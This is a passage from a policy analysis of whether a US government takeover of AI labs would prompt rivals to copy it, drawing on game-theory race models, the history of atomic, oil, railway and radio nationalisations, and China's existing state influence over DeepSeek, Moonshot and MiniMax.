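| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |

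With a shared cost of 10, the country should accelerate whether or not its rival does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a cost of 25, it prefers to hold back if its rival does too. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as in Jervis's Stag Hunt.

In both columns, however, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate as well. The shared harm does not affect this choice, because both countries suffer it as soon as either accelerates. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. In the illustration, if joining the race raised the shared harm by more than 16, the country would do better to let its rival race alone.

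Governments can also change their minds, so the report includes a version with repeated rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI, and the countries then earn an interim return from the AI they already have. If each country has to stick to one strategy throughout, restraint by both is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − shared cost] < interim return when both hold back − interim return from accelerating alone.

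With a shared cost of 10, the part in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to be worth about 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to be worth over 6 more. Restraint is therefore much harder to keep up when both countries think AGI is close.

If the countries can react to each other's past choices, each can threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. This threat can deter both from accelerating if they expect AGI to take a long time and benefit more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from a race. But it works only if each side can see what the other is doing. A US takeover that classified the labs' work would make US activity harder to see, even if the US had no plan to accelerate.

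### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. It argues that on these assumptions a race would be extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could become powerful enough to end democracy at home.

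Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. Each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. In their numerical example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could be enough to prevent a race.

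That result depends heavily on the value of zero given to being left behind. If being left behind were worth −50, a state would need to be more than 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. Katzke and Futerman say that a state at an enemy's mercy is in the worst possible position, which suggests a value closer to −50. They could reply that a race might end in war or human extinction, which is just as bad. If a race were also worth −50, a state would lose nothing by holding back. So the amount of trust needed depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race.

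In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a state would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, while in a trust dilemma it would rather both held back. Katzke and Futerman believe states face a trust dilemma, which in RAND's terms means the shared cost is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and argues that governments will worry more about the immediate danger of defeat than the later danger of misaligned AI. On these assumptions, a state that paused alone would always lose.

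Neither view can be right for every government, because each government's choice depends on what its leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the officials think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, they will build theirs first.

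The two sides agree that a state should race if it thinks the Americans are racing, because this is the best response in a trust dilemma as well as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about preventing the first move, but under their model a rival that interpreted a US takeover as that move would have no reason to hold back. For similar reasons, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) urges the United States to avoid provoking a race.

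A newer model allows a state to hold back while its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, suppose that one state is ahead and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause, and neither would start racing even if the other did. A state far behind would add to the danger by racing too, and would have little chance of winning.

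### Why a takeover is different from a race

These models describe how fast a state develops AI but leave out who owns the labs. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments already guide what their companies do, so the countries in their model have no reason to take those companies over. An actual takeover might speed the United States up by pooling the labs' chips, or slow it down through bureaucracy and resignations. If the US government took over the labs to make AI safer, the project might look more like RAND's baseline strategy than its accelerated one.

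The rival is also unsure whether taking over its own labs would speed them up. If it concludes that the US takeover has started a race, it should go faster under both the RAND model and the trust dilemma. But if its officials would run the labs badly, it would go faster by leaving them in private hands and giving them more money and chips.

If the takeover slowed the Americans down, it could lead to what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. A rival in that position would react strongly to the takeover by racing, perhaps with its private labs, but would not copy it.

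### A worked example

An invented example can separate the decision about ownership from the decision about speed. Let V = 100 be the value that a state puts on being first to AGI. Let s be the change in its chance of being first if it takes over its labs. Let c = 8 be the cost of the takeover, including compensation, lost investment and disruption. Finally, let k be the extra gain from a takeover once the United States has carried out its own. The state takes over its labs if

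sV − c + k > 0.

The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

| Effect of a takeover on the state's chance of being first | Before the US acts (k = 0) | After the US acts (k = 6) | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10 percentage points (s = 0.10) | +2 | +8 | Takes over its labs anyway |
| Up 5 points (s = 0.05) | −3 | +3 | Follows the US |
| Down 5 points (s = −0.05) | −13 | −7 | Leaves its labs alone |

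Only the state in the middle row follows the United States. Its own case for a takeover was slightly too weak, and the American decision made it strong enough. The state in the top row would have taken over its labs anyway. The state in the bottom row expects its officials to slow the labs down, so it would follow only if k were more than 13.

If k is negative, the US takeover makes a foreign one less likely. Suppose the state in the top row saw a chance to profit from the US takeover by keeping its own labs private, making k −4. Its total would fall from +2 to −2, and it would drop its planned takeover.

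Greater fear of the United States would not always lead a state to copy it. In the example, a frightened government might value being first at 200 instead of 100. With s = 0.05 and k = 0, its total would rise from −3 to +2, and it would take over its labs. With s = −0.05, a takeover would slow it down, and the total would fall from −13 to −18. A stronger desire to win should then make the government less willing to take over its labs.

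Even if a takeover has a positive total, it may not be the best choice, because the state may be able to gain control in ways that have fewer drawbacks. Suppose strict licensing had drawbacks worth 4 units and raised the state's chance of being first by three percentage points. Before the US acted, licensing would be worth −1. If it brought 5 of the 6 extra units that a takeover would bring afterwards, it would be worth +4, compared with +3 for the takeover. The state would then follow the United States by licensing its own labs rather than taking them over.

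### What could make copying more attractive

A US takeover would probably raise k most quickly by making a rival state fear American intentions. Even if state ownership does not speed up AI development, it lets the rival's government guard model weights more closely and ensure that its own forces have access to the best models. These benefits would matter more if its officials thought the US was preparing to use AI against them. They would have more reason to think so if the Pentagon ran the US labs than if a civilian department did.

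The United States might not notice it was causing this fear. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any country that objected to it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. A government that thinks this way will treat a rival's countermeasures as proof of bad intentions and respond with more of its own. Secrecy would make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

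A takeover might also change what foreign officials believe about the technology. If American leaders had seen the labs' unreleased models and then paid hundreds of billions of dollars for the companies, a rival might conclude that superintelligence was closer than it had thought. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. The rival could be wrong, since Washington might have bought the labs because they were going bankrupt.

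Evidence that state control works would be more persuasive than fear, but would take longer to appear. Reorganising the labs might disrupt them for months, and the government might keep the results secret. If the project produced better models than the private labs had, other states might become more optimistic about taking over their own labs, while a visible failure would make them more pessimistic. In the example, each extra percentage point on s is worth one unit, or an eighth of the cost of a takeover.

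Other countries might also lose access to American models, as they did during the Fable 5 suspension in June 2026. A longer ban would hurt a country whose businesses and government relied on those models, but would make little difference to a rival that already used its own. The risk of losing access is also a better reason to have a domestic AI industry than to nationalise one. A government could reduce that risk by subsidising private companies or adopting open-weight models from elsewhere.

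A US takeover would make it easier for other governments to defend their own takeovers at home. Opponents of nationalisation often argue that successful economies leave technology to private companies, and they would struggle to make that argument if the United States had just seized OpenAI. This would matter most to a government that wanted control but feared its voters, courts or investors, and would matter little to one that already gave its companies orders.

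### What could make copying less attractive

After a US takeover, a country with private labs could hire researchers who left the American labs and win over those labs' foreign customers. It would lose much of this advantage if it nationalised its labs too.

These opportunities need not be very large to change the decision. In the middle row of the table, the state follows because k is 6. If it could gain 4 by attracting American staff and customers, but would lose that gain by taking over its labs, k would fall to 2 and its total to −1, so it would leave the labs alone.

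Friendly countries might also be less afraid. Jervis notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. A state that expected the United States to defend it could similarly welcome an American takeover, provided it still trusted Washington to share the benefits.

### Two theories of military imitation

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave an influential explanation of why armies copy each other. Waltz argued that states have to compete because no higher authority protects them, and that those that ignore a successful method risk falling behind. States therefore tend to copy the military innovations of the most capable country, and the main competitors come to resemble each other. After Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, for example, other European powers adopted versions of its general staff.

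On this theory, a successful American takeover would lead the strongest rivals to bring their own AI work under similar control, and the pressure to do so would increase as the American lead grew. Small states would have less reason to copy the takeover because they were never competing for first place. Waltz described a general tendency and did not say how quickly it would work, so a few months without any foreign takeovers would be little evidence against the theory.

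The theory would be hard to defend if state control gave the United States a clear lead and a capable, frightened rival still kept its labs independent for years without falling further behind. A rush to copy a takeover that had visibly failed would also be hard to explain with the theory, because Waltz expected states to copy what works. The evidence would be less clear if a rival matched American AI with private labs, because it would have copied the capability, which is what matters in a war, but not the form of ownership.

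Michael Horowitz paid more attention to whether states can copy an innovation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are very expensive and require a navy to learn a new way of fighting, so few countries have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it because it did not fit the way they operated.

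Nationalising an AI lab looks difficult both financially and organisationally. The government would have to pay for the lab or accept the damage to investment from seizing it without payment, and then keep buying chips. Its defence ministry would also have to manage researchers who are used to setting their own direction. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that few states would copy the United States successfully, and that those with old and rigid military bureaucracies would find it hardest, even if rich.

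Horowitz's theory is about whether a state can make good use of a lab it takes over, so a nationalisation decree, which almost any government can issue, would not be evidence against it. The theory would look wrong if several governments with little money and inflexible defence ministries took over their labs and soon produced frontier models. It would also look weaker if wealthy governments with adaptable institutions ran labs no better than everybody else.

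In the worked example, Waltz focuses mostly on the pressure that raises k, and Horowitz on the obstacles that raise c and lower s. Both theories can be right about a rich, well-organised rival, which would have the motive and the means to copy a successful takeover. They differ on a state that feels badly threatened but could not run a lab well. Waltz's theory suggests it would try to copy the Americans anyway. Horowitz would expect it to look for something it could do better, such as joining an alliance, sabotaging the American project or negotiating limits on it.

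## How other states responded to earlier government takeovers

Governments have taken control of important technologies before, and historians can now check what their rivals knew at the time. This section examines when foreign officials learned of each takeover, when they responded, and whether they were already heading the same way. It begins with the atomic bomb, the usual comparison for a government takeover of AI, although oil and railways are closer parallels in some respects.

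### The Soviet Union and the bomb

Soviet physicists were thinking about atomic weapons before the Manhattan Project. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) urged the military to start a programme, against the advice of leading Moscow scientists. The German invasion that June stopped nearly all the research.

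The best-known warning about the American project came from Georgii Flerov, a physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that anyone could say whether the letter alone made a difference.

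Soviet spies had already told Moscow more than Flerov knew. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin acted on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived, some of it about German research. He ordered the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Wilson Center's archive has published the order as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), though the committee was Soviet, not Ukrainian.

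The new project stayed small for three years. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, complained to Beria about the lack of support. His 1944 letter (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*) described a "colossal" effort abroad and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, were then working on the whole Soviet project, while the Manhattan Project had employed more than a hundred times as many.

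On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee under Beria and made the bomb a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. The following January he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale", as Kurchatov recorded that evening (*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1946). By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a plutonium design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied from Los Alamos. The early date alarmed the Americans, although Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

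Stalin therefore knew about the Western work for years before he gave his own project serious resources. Evidence of a secret programme led him to approve a laboratory, but he funded an atomic industry only after the American bomb had worked. He did not expect a war soon, and Holloway thinks he was more worried that the United States would use its monopoly on the bomb to dictate the post-war settlement.

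The American bomb probably determined the timing and scale of the Soviet programme, but not whether there would be one. Holloway believes that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if President Truman had told him openly about the American one, and that Soviet physicists could have built it without espionage, only more slowly. It is much harder to believe that a country that had just lost some 26 million people would have spent so much so quickly without Hiroshima.

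Stalin copied an American weapon, but the Soviet state already owned every laboratory and factory in the country, so the case cannot show whether a rival would copy American ownership. It is more useful as evidence about secrecy, because an attentive reader of physics journals detected the American project after secrecy stopped papers from appearing. Frontier AI labs already publish little about their best methods, so a foreign government could learn less from missing papers. It would learn more if a lab suddenly stopped releasing products or if well-known researchers dropped out of public view.

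### Britain after the Americans stopped sharing

Britain had its own atomic bomb project before the United States committed to one. The report of Britain's Maud Committee reached Moscow in October 1941, and American officials briefed President Roosevelt on it the same month. In July 1942 the minister in charge, John Anderson, advised Churchill to move the work to the United States because Britain could not support a project of that size. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed privately that full collaboration should continue after the war, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*.

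Congress ended US nuclear collaboration with Britain in August 1946 by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which the British called the McMahon Act. The law barred Americans from sharing nuclear information even with close allies. On 8 January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers secretly authorised work on a British bomb, and Britain tested it on 3 October 1952.

Britain began preparing to build a bomb before the Americans shut it out, though those dates alone suggest that it built one because of the exclusion. In September 1945, according to Andrew Brown, officials drew up contingency plans for making plutonium. Ministers approved a plutonium reactor at Windscale that December, eight months before the McMahon Act. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by the UK government's historians, adds that Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, told Parliament in November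 1945 that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make bombs, and nobody contradicted him.

The American law probably had more effect on the argument about money. In October 1946 two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, objected that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and won. Neither Dalton nor Cripps was at the January meeting. If Britain had still had access to American plants and data, their objection would have been stronger, and ministers might have settled for a smaller programme.

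Britain would probably have built a bomb anyway, though perhaps a cheaper one. It kept its weapons after Congress restored nuclear cooperation in 1958, and later bought American Polaris missiles to save money and put British warheads on them. American help reduced what Britain had to build for itself, but successive governments still wanted a force that no other country could withhold.

### France took much longer

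French physicists had also started early. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team applied for a patent on a uranium explosive in 1939, and several French scientists spent the war working on the Allied project in Canada. In October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima, Charles de Gaulle's government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique, a state agency to direct atomic research.

The agency did not set out to make a bomb. Joliot-Curie, its first scientific head, was a communist who opposed atomic weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Officials began preparing seriously to build a weapon at the end of 1954. Félix Gaillard, then prime minister, ordered a test in April 1958, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960.

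By then French leaders had new reasons to want a bomb. France had lost a war in Indochina, and its allies were rearming West Germany. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet prime minister threatened Paris and London with rockets, while the United States pressed France and Britain to withdraw from Egypt. Hiroshima is a good explanation for the French agency but not for a bomb that came more than fourteen years later. In 1950 the French government, which had quickly taken control of atomic research, had no plan to use it to build a weapon.

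### Sweden and Canada chose not to build one

Sweden had uranium, good engineers and an obvious enemy. Its military research institute began studying atomic weapons in 1945. Two years later the government founded the company AB Atomenergi to develop reactors, keeping four-sevenths of the shares and leaving the rest to private industry. In the 1950s the supreme commander of the armed forces publicly called for Sweden to acquire atomic weapons.

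Sweden's governing Social Democrats could not agree on whether to build a nuclear bomb. Some officers feared that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft and other conventional weapons, and many officials privately expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union, despite Sweden's neutrality. The government kept the option open by funding research and postponing the decision. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up the option of building a bomb.

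Canada was even better placed to build a bomb. It hosted a large Allied nuclear laboratory during the war, and in September 1945 it started the first reactor outside the United States. That December the minister responsible, C. D. Howe, told Parliament that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs. It never made any, although it kept American nuclear weapons on its soil from 1963 to 1984.

Canada did nationalise a company, Eldorado, a private mining firm that produced and refined uranium the Allied bomb projects needed. The Canadian government began secretly buying its shares in 1942 and expropriated the rest in 1944. Of all the atomic cases, this looks most like a takeover that followed an American one, since Canada would have had little reason to own a uranium refinery without the Allied programme. Canada wanted to supply that programme and control the ore, which it could do without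 a bomb of its own.

Sweden and Canada show that even a very capable state may choose not to copy a rival's or an ally's weapon. Both could reasonably expect American protection, and cost was also a major factor for Sweden. France was a US ally, but it built its own weapon because its government no longer trusted American protection.

### When one oil seizure led to another

The atomic states mostly built new organisations, whereas oil producers took over existing companies, as a government would have to do with an AI lab. There have been enough oil nationalisations for researchers to study them statistically. Mahdavi counts 45 since the 1930s, most of them in the 1970s.

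Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argued that each seizure showed other governments how much power the oil companies really had. After Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938 and Iran did so in 1951, the companies shut both countries out of international markets, and other producers who saw this held back. But when Algeria and Libya seized foreign oil assets in 1971, their example encouraged other governments.

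A takeover can therefore make takeovers in other countries less likely if the government that goes first visibly suffers for it. In the worked example of the takeover decision, the extra gain k would have been negative for an oil producer watching Iran in 1951 and positive for one watching Libya twenty years later.

But oil producers also had a common reason to act. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2002 and found that governments were more likely to seize oil companies when prices were high and political institutions were weak. In their model, the government cannot credibly promise not to expropriate and the company cannot credibly promise to pay high taxes, so a jump in the oil price makes seizure tempting even if the state will run the industry less efficiently. A dozen governments could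 therefore decide to seize oil companies in the same year without influencing each other. A startling new AI model could likewise lead several governments to nationalise independently at about the same time.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, tried to separate the two explanations using 62 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. A country counts as nationalising in the year it sets up an oil company with majority state ownership. The statistical model estimates the chance of this happening in each country and year, roughly as follows:

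log-odds of nationalising = country effect + a × oil price shock + b × number of nationalisations last year + other factors.

Mahdavi's model estimates how other countries' oil seizures affect a government's likelihood of seizing its own oil industry. It accounts for the oil price, democracy, membership of the oil cartel OPEC, income and the age of the country's oil industry. If governments were responding only to the price, the estimated effect should be close to zero. Mahdavi found that it was clearly positive. The effect was strongest one year after other countries' seizures and largely disappeared within about four. It was also stronger for seizures in the same region.

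The oil price still mattered a great deal. A price three standard deviations above its usual level raised the estimated chance of nationalisation from about 1 per cent a year to 4 per cent. After the 1973–74 price shock, the estimate rose for all 29 countries that had not yet nationalised. Gabon's went from 9 to 34 per cent in one year.

The evidence for imitation is weaker than it appears, because the worldwide number of seizures in the previous year is the same for every country. If something else made governments bolder in the early 1970s, such as the oil companies' declining bargaining power, its effect could easily look like imitation in the model. The regional result is more convincing because it compares countries with different neighbours in the same year, though neighbours also share politics and trade. Mahdavi acknowledges that the study cannot support strong causal claims.

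Some direct evidence shows that officials looked abroad. When Brazil's leader, Getúlio Vargas, planned a national oil agency in the late 1930s, his commission cited the state companies of Argentina and Bolivia as examples to follow. But Saudi Arabia waited until 1974 to nationalise, 23 years after Iran. Mahdavi attributes the delay partly to Saudi Arabia's larger share of oil profits. It was splitting them almost equally with the United States, while Iran had been getting much less than Britain.

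A later book, Mahdavi (2020), also stressed what leaders learn from other countries' takeovers. It combined the data with interviews of oil experts and found that leaders' expectations about their survival in office mattered too. Two reviewers in the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nationalizing Natural Resources* objected that the book left other explanations unaddressed.

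Even on the most favourable reading, the oil evidence concerns a different kind of following from the one people fear with AI. The governments Mahdavi studied were taking property from foreign companies, whose home governments might organise a boycott or worse, and they copied each other because earlier seizures had made such retaliation less likely. A country that nationalised a lab belonging to its own citizens would run much less risk of retaliation, so an American example would reassure it less. The oil evidence would apply better to a government thinking of seizing an American company's data centre on its territory.

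### Railways and strong neighbours

Governments nationalised more than 50,000 miles of railway between 1860 and 1910, about a tenth of all the track built by then. Railways made money from passengers and freight but could also carry an army to the border. That makes them the best historical test of whether military fear leads states to take over a civilian industry.

Bogart (2008), in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*, collected figures on railway ownership in 35 countries and colonies from 1860 to 1912. No source listed nationalised track for every year, so Bogart treated any fall in a country's private mileage as a nationalisation and checked the largest ones against official reports. The strength of a country's neighbours came from an index of their military spending, soldiers, energy use, iron and steel output, and population. The basic equation was:

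share of track nationalised = country effect + year effect + b × neighbours' strength five years earlier + other factors.

The country effect removes permanent differences, such as geography. The year effect removes anything that influenced every country at once, such as a worldwide slump. Mahdavi's model could remove only one such shared influence, the oil price. Bogart found that a country tended to nationalise more of its track after its neighbours had become stronger. Governments also nationalised more when they faced fewer checks from parliaments and voters. Both findings are in the abstract of the published version, *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems* (Bogart, 2009).

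This supports the idea that a threatened state will take control of a useful industry. But Bogart measured neighbours' strength, not whether they had nationalised their own railways. A country next to a powerful state with private railways would have faced the same pressure. For AI, the result suggests that foreign governments would respond to American strength whoever owned the labs. A takeover would add to the pressure only if it made the United States stronger or more frightening.

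The individual histories don't follow a simple pattern. France faced a dangerous neighbour to the east, yet it left its eastern lines in private hands and nationalised western ones. Japan's army had long wanted state railways, but parliament rejected a nationalisation bill in 1891 and passed one only in 1906, after the war with Russia. Japanese ministers did cite a foreign example, but it was Prussia's success in public finance, which had been obvious for many years. State railways supplied nearly a fifth of Prussian government revenue, and the ministers said that Japan could expect similar profits.

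In 1891, Swiss voters rejected a plan to buy one railway company, but they later approved a plan to buy five. Japanese and Swiss companies could see a takeover coming for years, and Bogart suspects they built less track while they waited.

Bogart also found that railway networks grew more slowly after large nationalisations. The preferred estimate is that an increase of 13 percentage points in the nationalised share reduced annual growth by about 1.3 points. That estimate relies on debatable assumptions about how political institutions affect railways, and a simpler regression showed almost no effect. If the slowdown was real, a state that nationalised out of fear may have ended up with a smaller network than its private companies would have built.

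### How the US Navy won and lost control of radio

The American armed forces once took control of radio when it was a new civilian technology, and then had to give it up. By 1912 the only important radio operator in the United States was American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company, and naval officers disliked depending on it. In late 1916 Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, asked Congress to have the government buy every commercial station within two years and license no new ones. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), part of an official naval history, describes the campaign.

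The president already had the power to take over radio stations in wartime. Daniels argued in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* in March 1917 that this power was not enough, because government stations could serve business in peacetime and protect the nation at all times. Marconi's managers and many radio engineers replied that state competition would end private invention. Congress had still not decided the matter by April 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and the Navy took over the stations, 59 in all.

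The Navy then used the war to make its control permanent. It bought the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and most of Marconi's coastal stations without asking Congress. The New York Herald (1918) reported that by December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations. Daniels seems to have thought that Congress would accept a monopoly that already existed.

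He was wrong. At the hearings that month, Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of taking over the industry "without the consent of Congress". The Republicans had just won control of both houses, and on 16 January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill. In July President Wilson agreed that in March 1920 the government would return the stations that were still privately owned. The Navy kept the stations it had bought, but it needed a new law to carry commercial messages on them, and Congress allowed this only where private service was inadequate.

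Most naval officers had already found another way to deal with British control of radio. Marconi was trying to buy exclusive rights to General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, then the best long-distance transmitter. It offered more than $3 million for 24 of them, according to Howeth (1963) in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*. The Navy opposed the sale and instead backed a new American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA was formed on 17 October 1919, with General Electric as its major shareholder, according to the Naval Submarine League. It soon absorbed American Marconi, which largely removed the foreign control that had worried the Navy, though the Navy had lost its own monopoly.

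Britain had no need to copy the American takeover of radio, because the British Post Office had already bought Marconi's coastal stations in Britain in 1909. Britain influenced American policy more than the reverse. American officials wanted control because they feared British dominance, and they ended up responding to a strong foreign company with a private American one.

Foreign governments might remember this if the US government took over its AI labs in an emergency. If they expected Congress to return the labs to their owners within a few years, they would have less reason to pay for a permanent takeover at home, unless they thought the military would keep copies of the models.

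### Which of these cases AI resembles

| Case | Civilian market before the takeover | Could the assets leave the country? | What foreigners could see | Cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | None | Scientists and designs could, factories could not | Little, apart from what spies reported, until Hiroshima | Very high |
| Oil | Large | Not the oilfields | A public decree and its consequences | Often low, unless foreign buyers organised a boycott |
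| Railways | Large | Not the track | A public debate, often lasting years | A high price, partly recovered from fares |
| US radio | Small but growing | Equipment and patents could | A public order | Moderate |
| Frontier AI | Large | Model weights and researchers could, data centres could not | The takeover, but perhaps not its results | Very high for a frontier project, low for licensing |

The atomic comparison needs care mainly because atomic energy had no civilian market. A democratic government that nationalised an AI lab would face opponents more like those who defeated Daniels. An authoritarian government could ignore many of them, and both the oil and railway studies found that governments with fewer domestic checks nationalised more.

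A government gains less from a takeover when the assets can leave. Bogart found that wealthier countries nationalised more when they already had dense railway networks, perhaps because the companies had spent their money and could not take the track elsewhere. A lab's data centres are also hard to move, but its researchers and model weights can go elsewhere. Governments might therefore find it easier to copy an American seizure of data centres than one of a whole lab.

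Oil ministers could see whether Iran or Libya still found buyers after nationalising their oil, and after August 1945 Stalin knew that the American atomic bomb project had succeeded. If Washington classified its AI project, a rival might have to decide on the basis of rumours, much as Stalin did in 1942, when he funded little more than a laboratory.

The clearest difference between the cases is how much the takeover cost to copy. By 1960 only three countries had followed the United States in testing a nuclear bomb, while dozens of governments had set up national oil companies by the end of the century. A state oil company could start earning money almost at once, whereas a frontier lab needs new chips every year to keep its position. If an American takeover of AI did spread, other governments would probably copy cheap measures such as licensing or a small public shareholding most widely,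 and very few would try to run a frontier project of their own.

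## Whether China would follow

China is the hardest case for these theories and precedents because it is the only US rival with frontier labs to take over. By the time US officials began improvising powers over American labs in 2026, Chinese officials had been using similar powers for years.

### What Beijing already controls

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register chatbots with the authorities to offer them to the public. The same rule requires a security assessment of any service that could sway public opinion. Its main purpose was censorship, but it also gives officials some control over releases. China has therefore had what the ladder of control calls conditional permission over a whole industry for more than three years. The US government imposed the same level of control on Anthropic for eighteen days in June 2026.

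The state also influences what the labs can build and whom they can sell to. The five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for government purchases of computing services, official evaluation of models and a national system for monitoring and dispatching compute, according to the Cairo Review. The agency that owns China's largest state companies is pressing them to build more data centres. A lab that needs chips, electricity or government customers has good reason to follow these plans before anyone orders it to.

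The Communist Party has its own ways of influencing companies. Those with at least three party members are supposed to have a party organisation. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. A 2017 law obliges companies to help the intelligence services when asked.

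Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, warn against assuming that the Chinese state simply commands its AI firms. They studied company constitutions, contracts and policy documents, and found that the state usually holds a minority stake in AI firms and leaves daily management to the founders. Local governments rely more on subsidies than on punishment, and the firms help to shape the rules. The evidence is good on formal arrangements but weaker on informal ones, as they partly acknowledge, because public documents don't record informal contact such as an official's phone call.

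### State money in the labs

*Built and Owned* (2026), by the investigative firm WireScreen, uses company filings to trace who owned China's leading AI start-ups as of 6 August. Its figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover their mainland operating companies, while those for MiniMax cover the whole group, which is listed in Hong Kong.

| Lab | Founder | State and other outside holdings |
|---|---|---|
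| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, 81.6% | A national AI fund, 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, 51.8% | Eighteen government bodies, 18.1% in total |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, 22.7% of shares, but 72.1% of votes when it listed in January | Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder, 12.6% |

Moonshot's eighteen government investors all invested through funds and partnerships, so none of them appears on the company's share register. The largest, the national pension fund, holds 7.4 per cent, and the smallest, which are local offices, hold about 0.1 per cent each. They would find it hard to act as one owner, and even together they could not outvote Yang.

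DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Rivals were hiring its researchers away, and it needed a market price for its employees' share options as well as money for data centres, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, and the internet company Tencent about 10 billion. The national AI fund supplied only about 1 billion but was the only outside investor to get a vote.

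The state put in much more in October, when DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). State investors supplied 27 per cent of that, up from 2 per cent in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. These investors included China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-owned phone companies.

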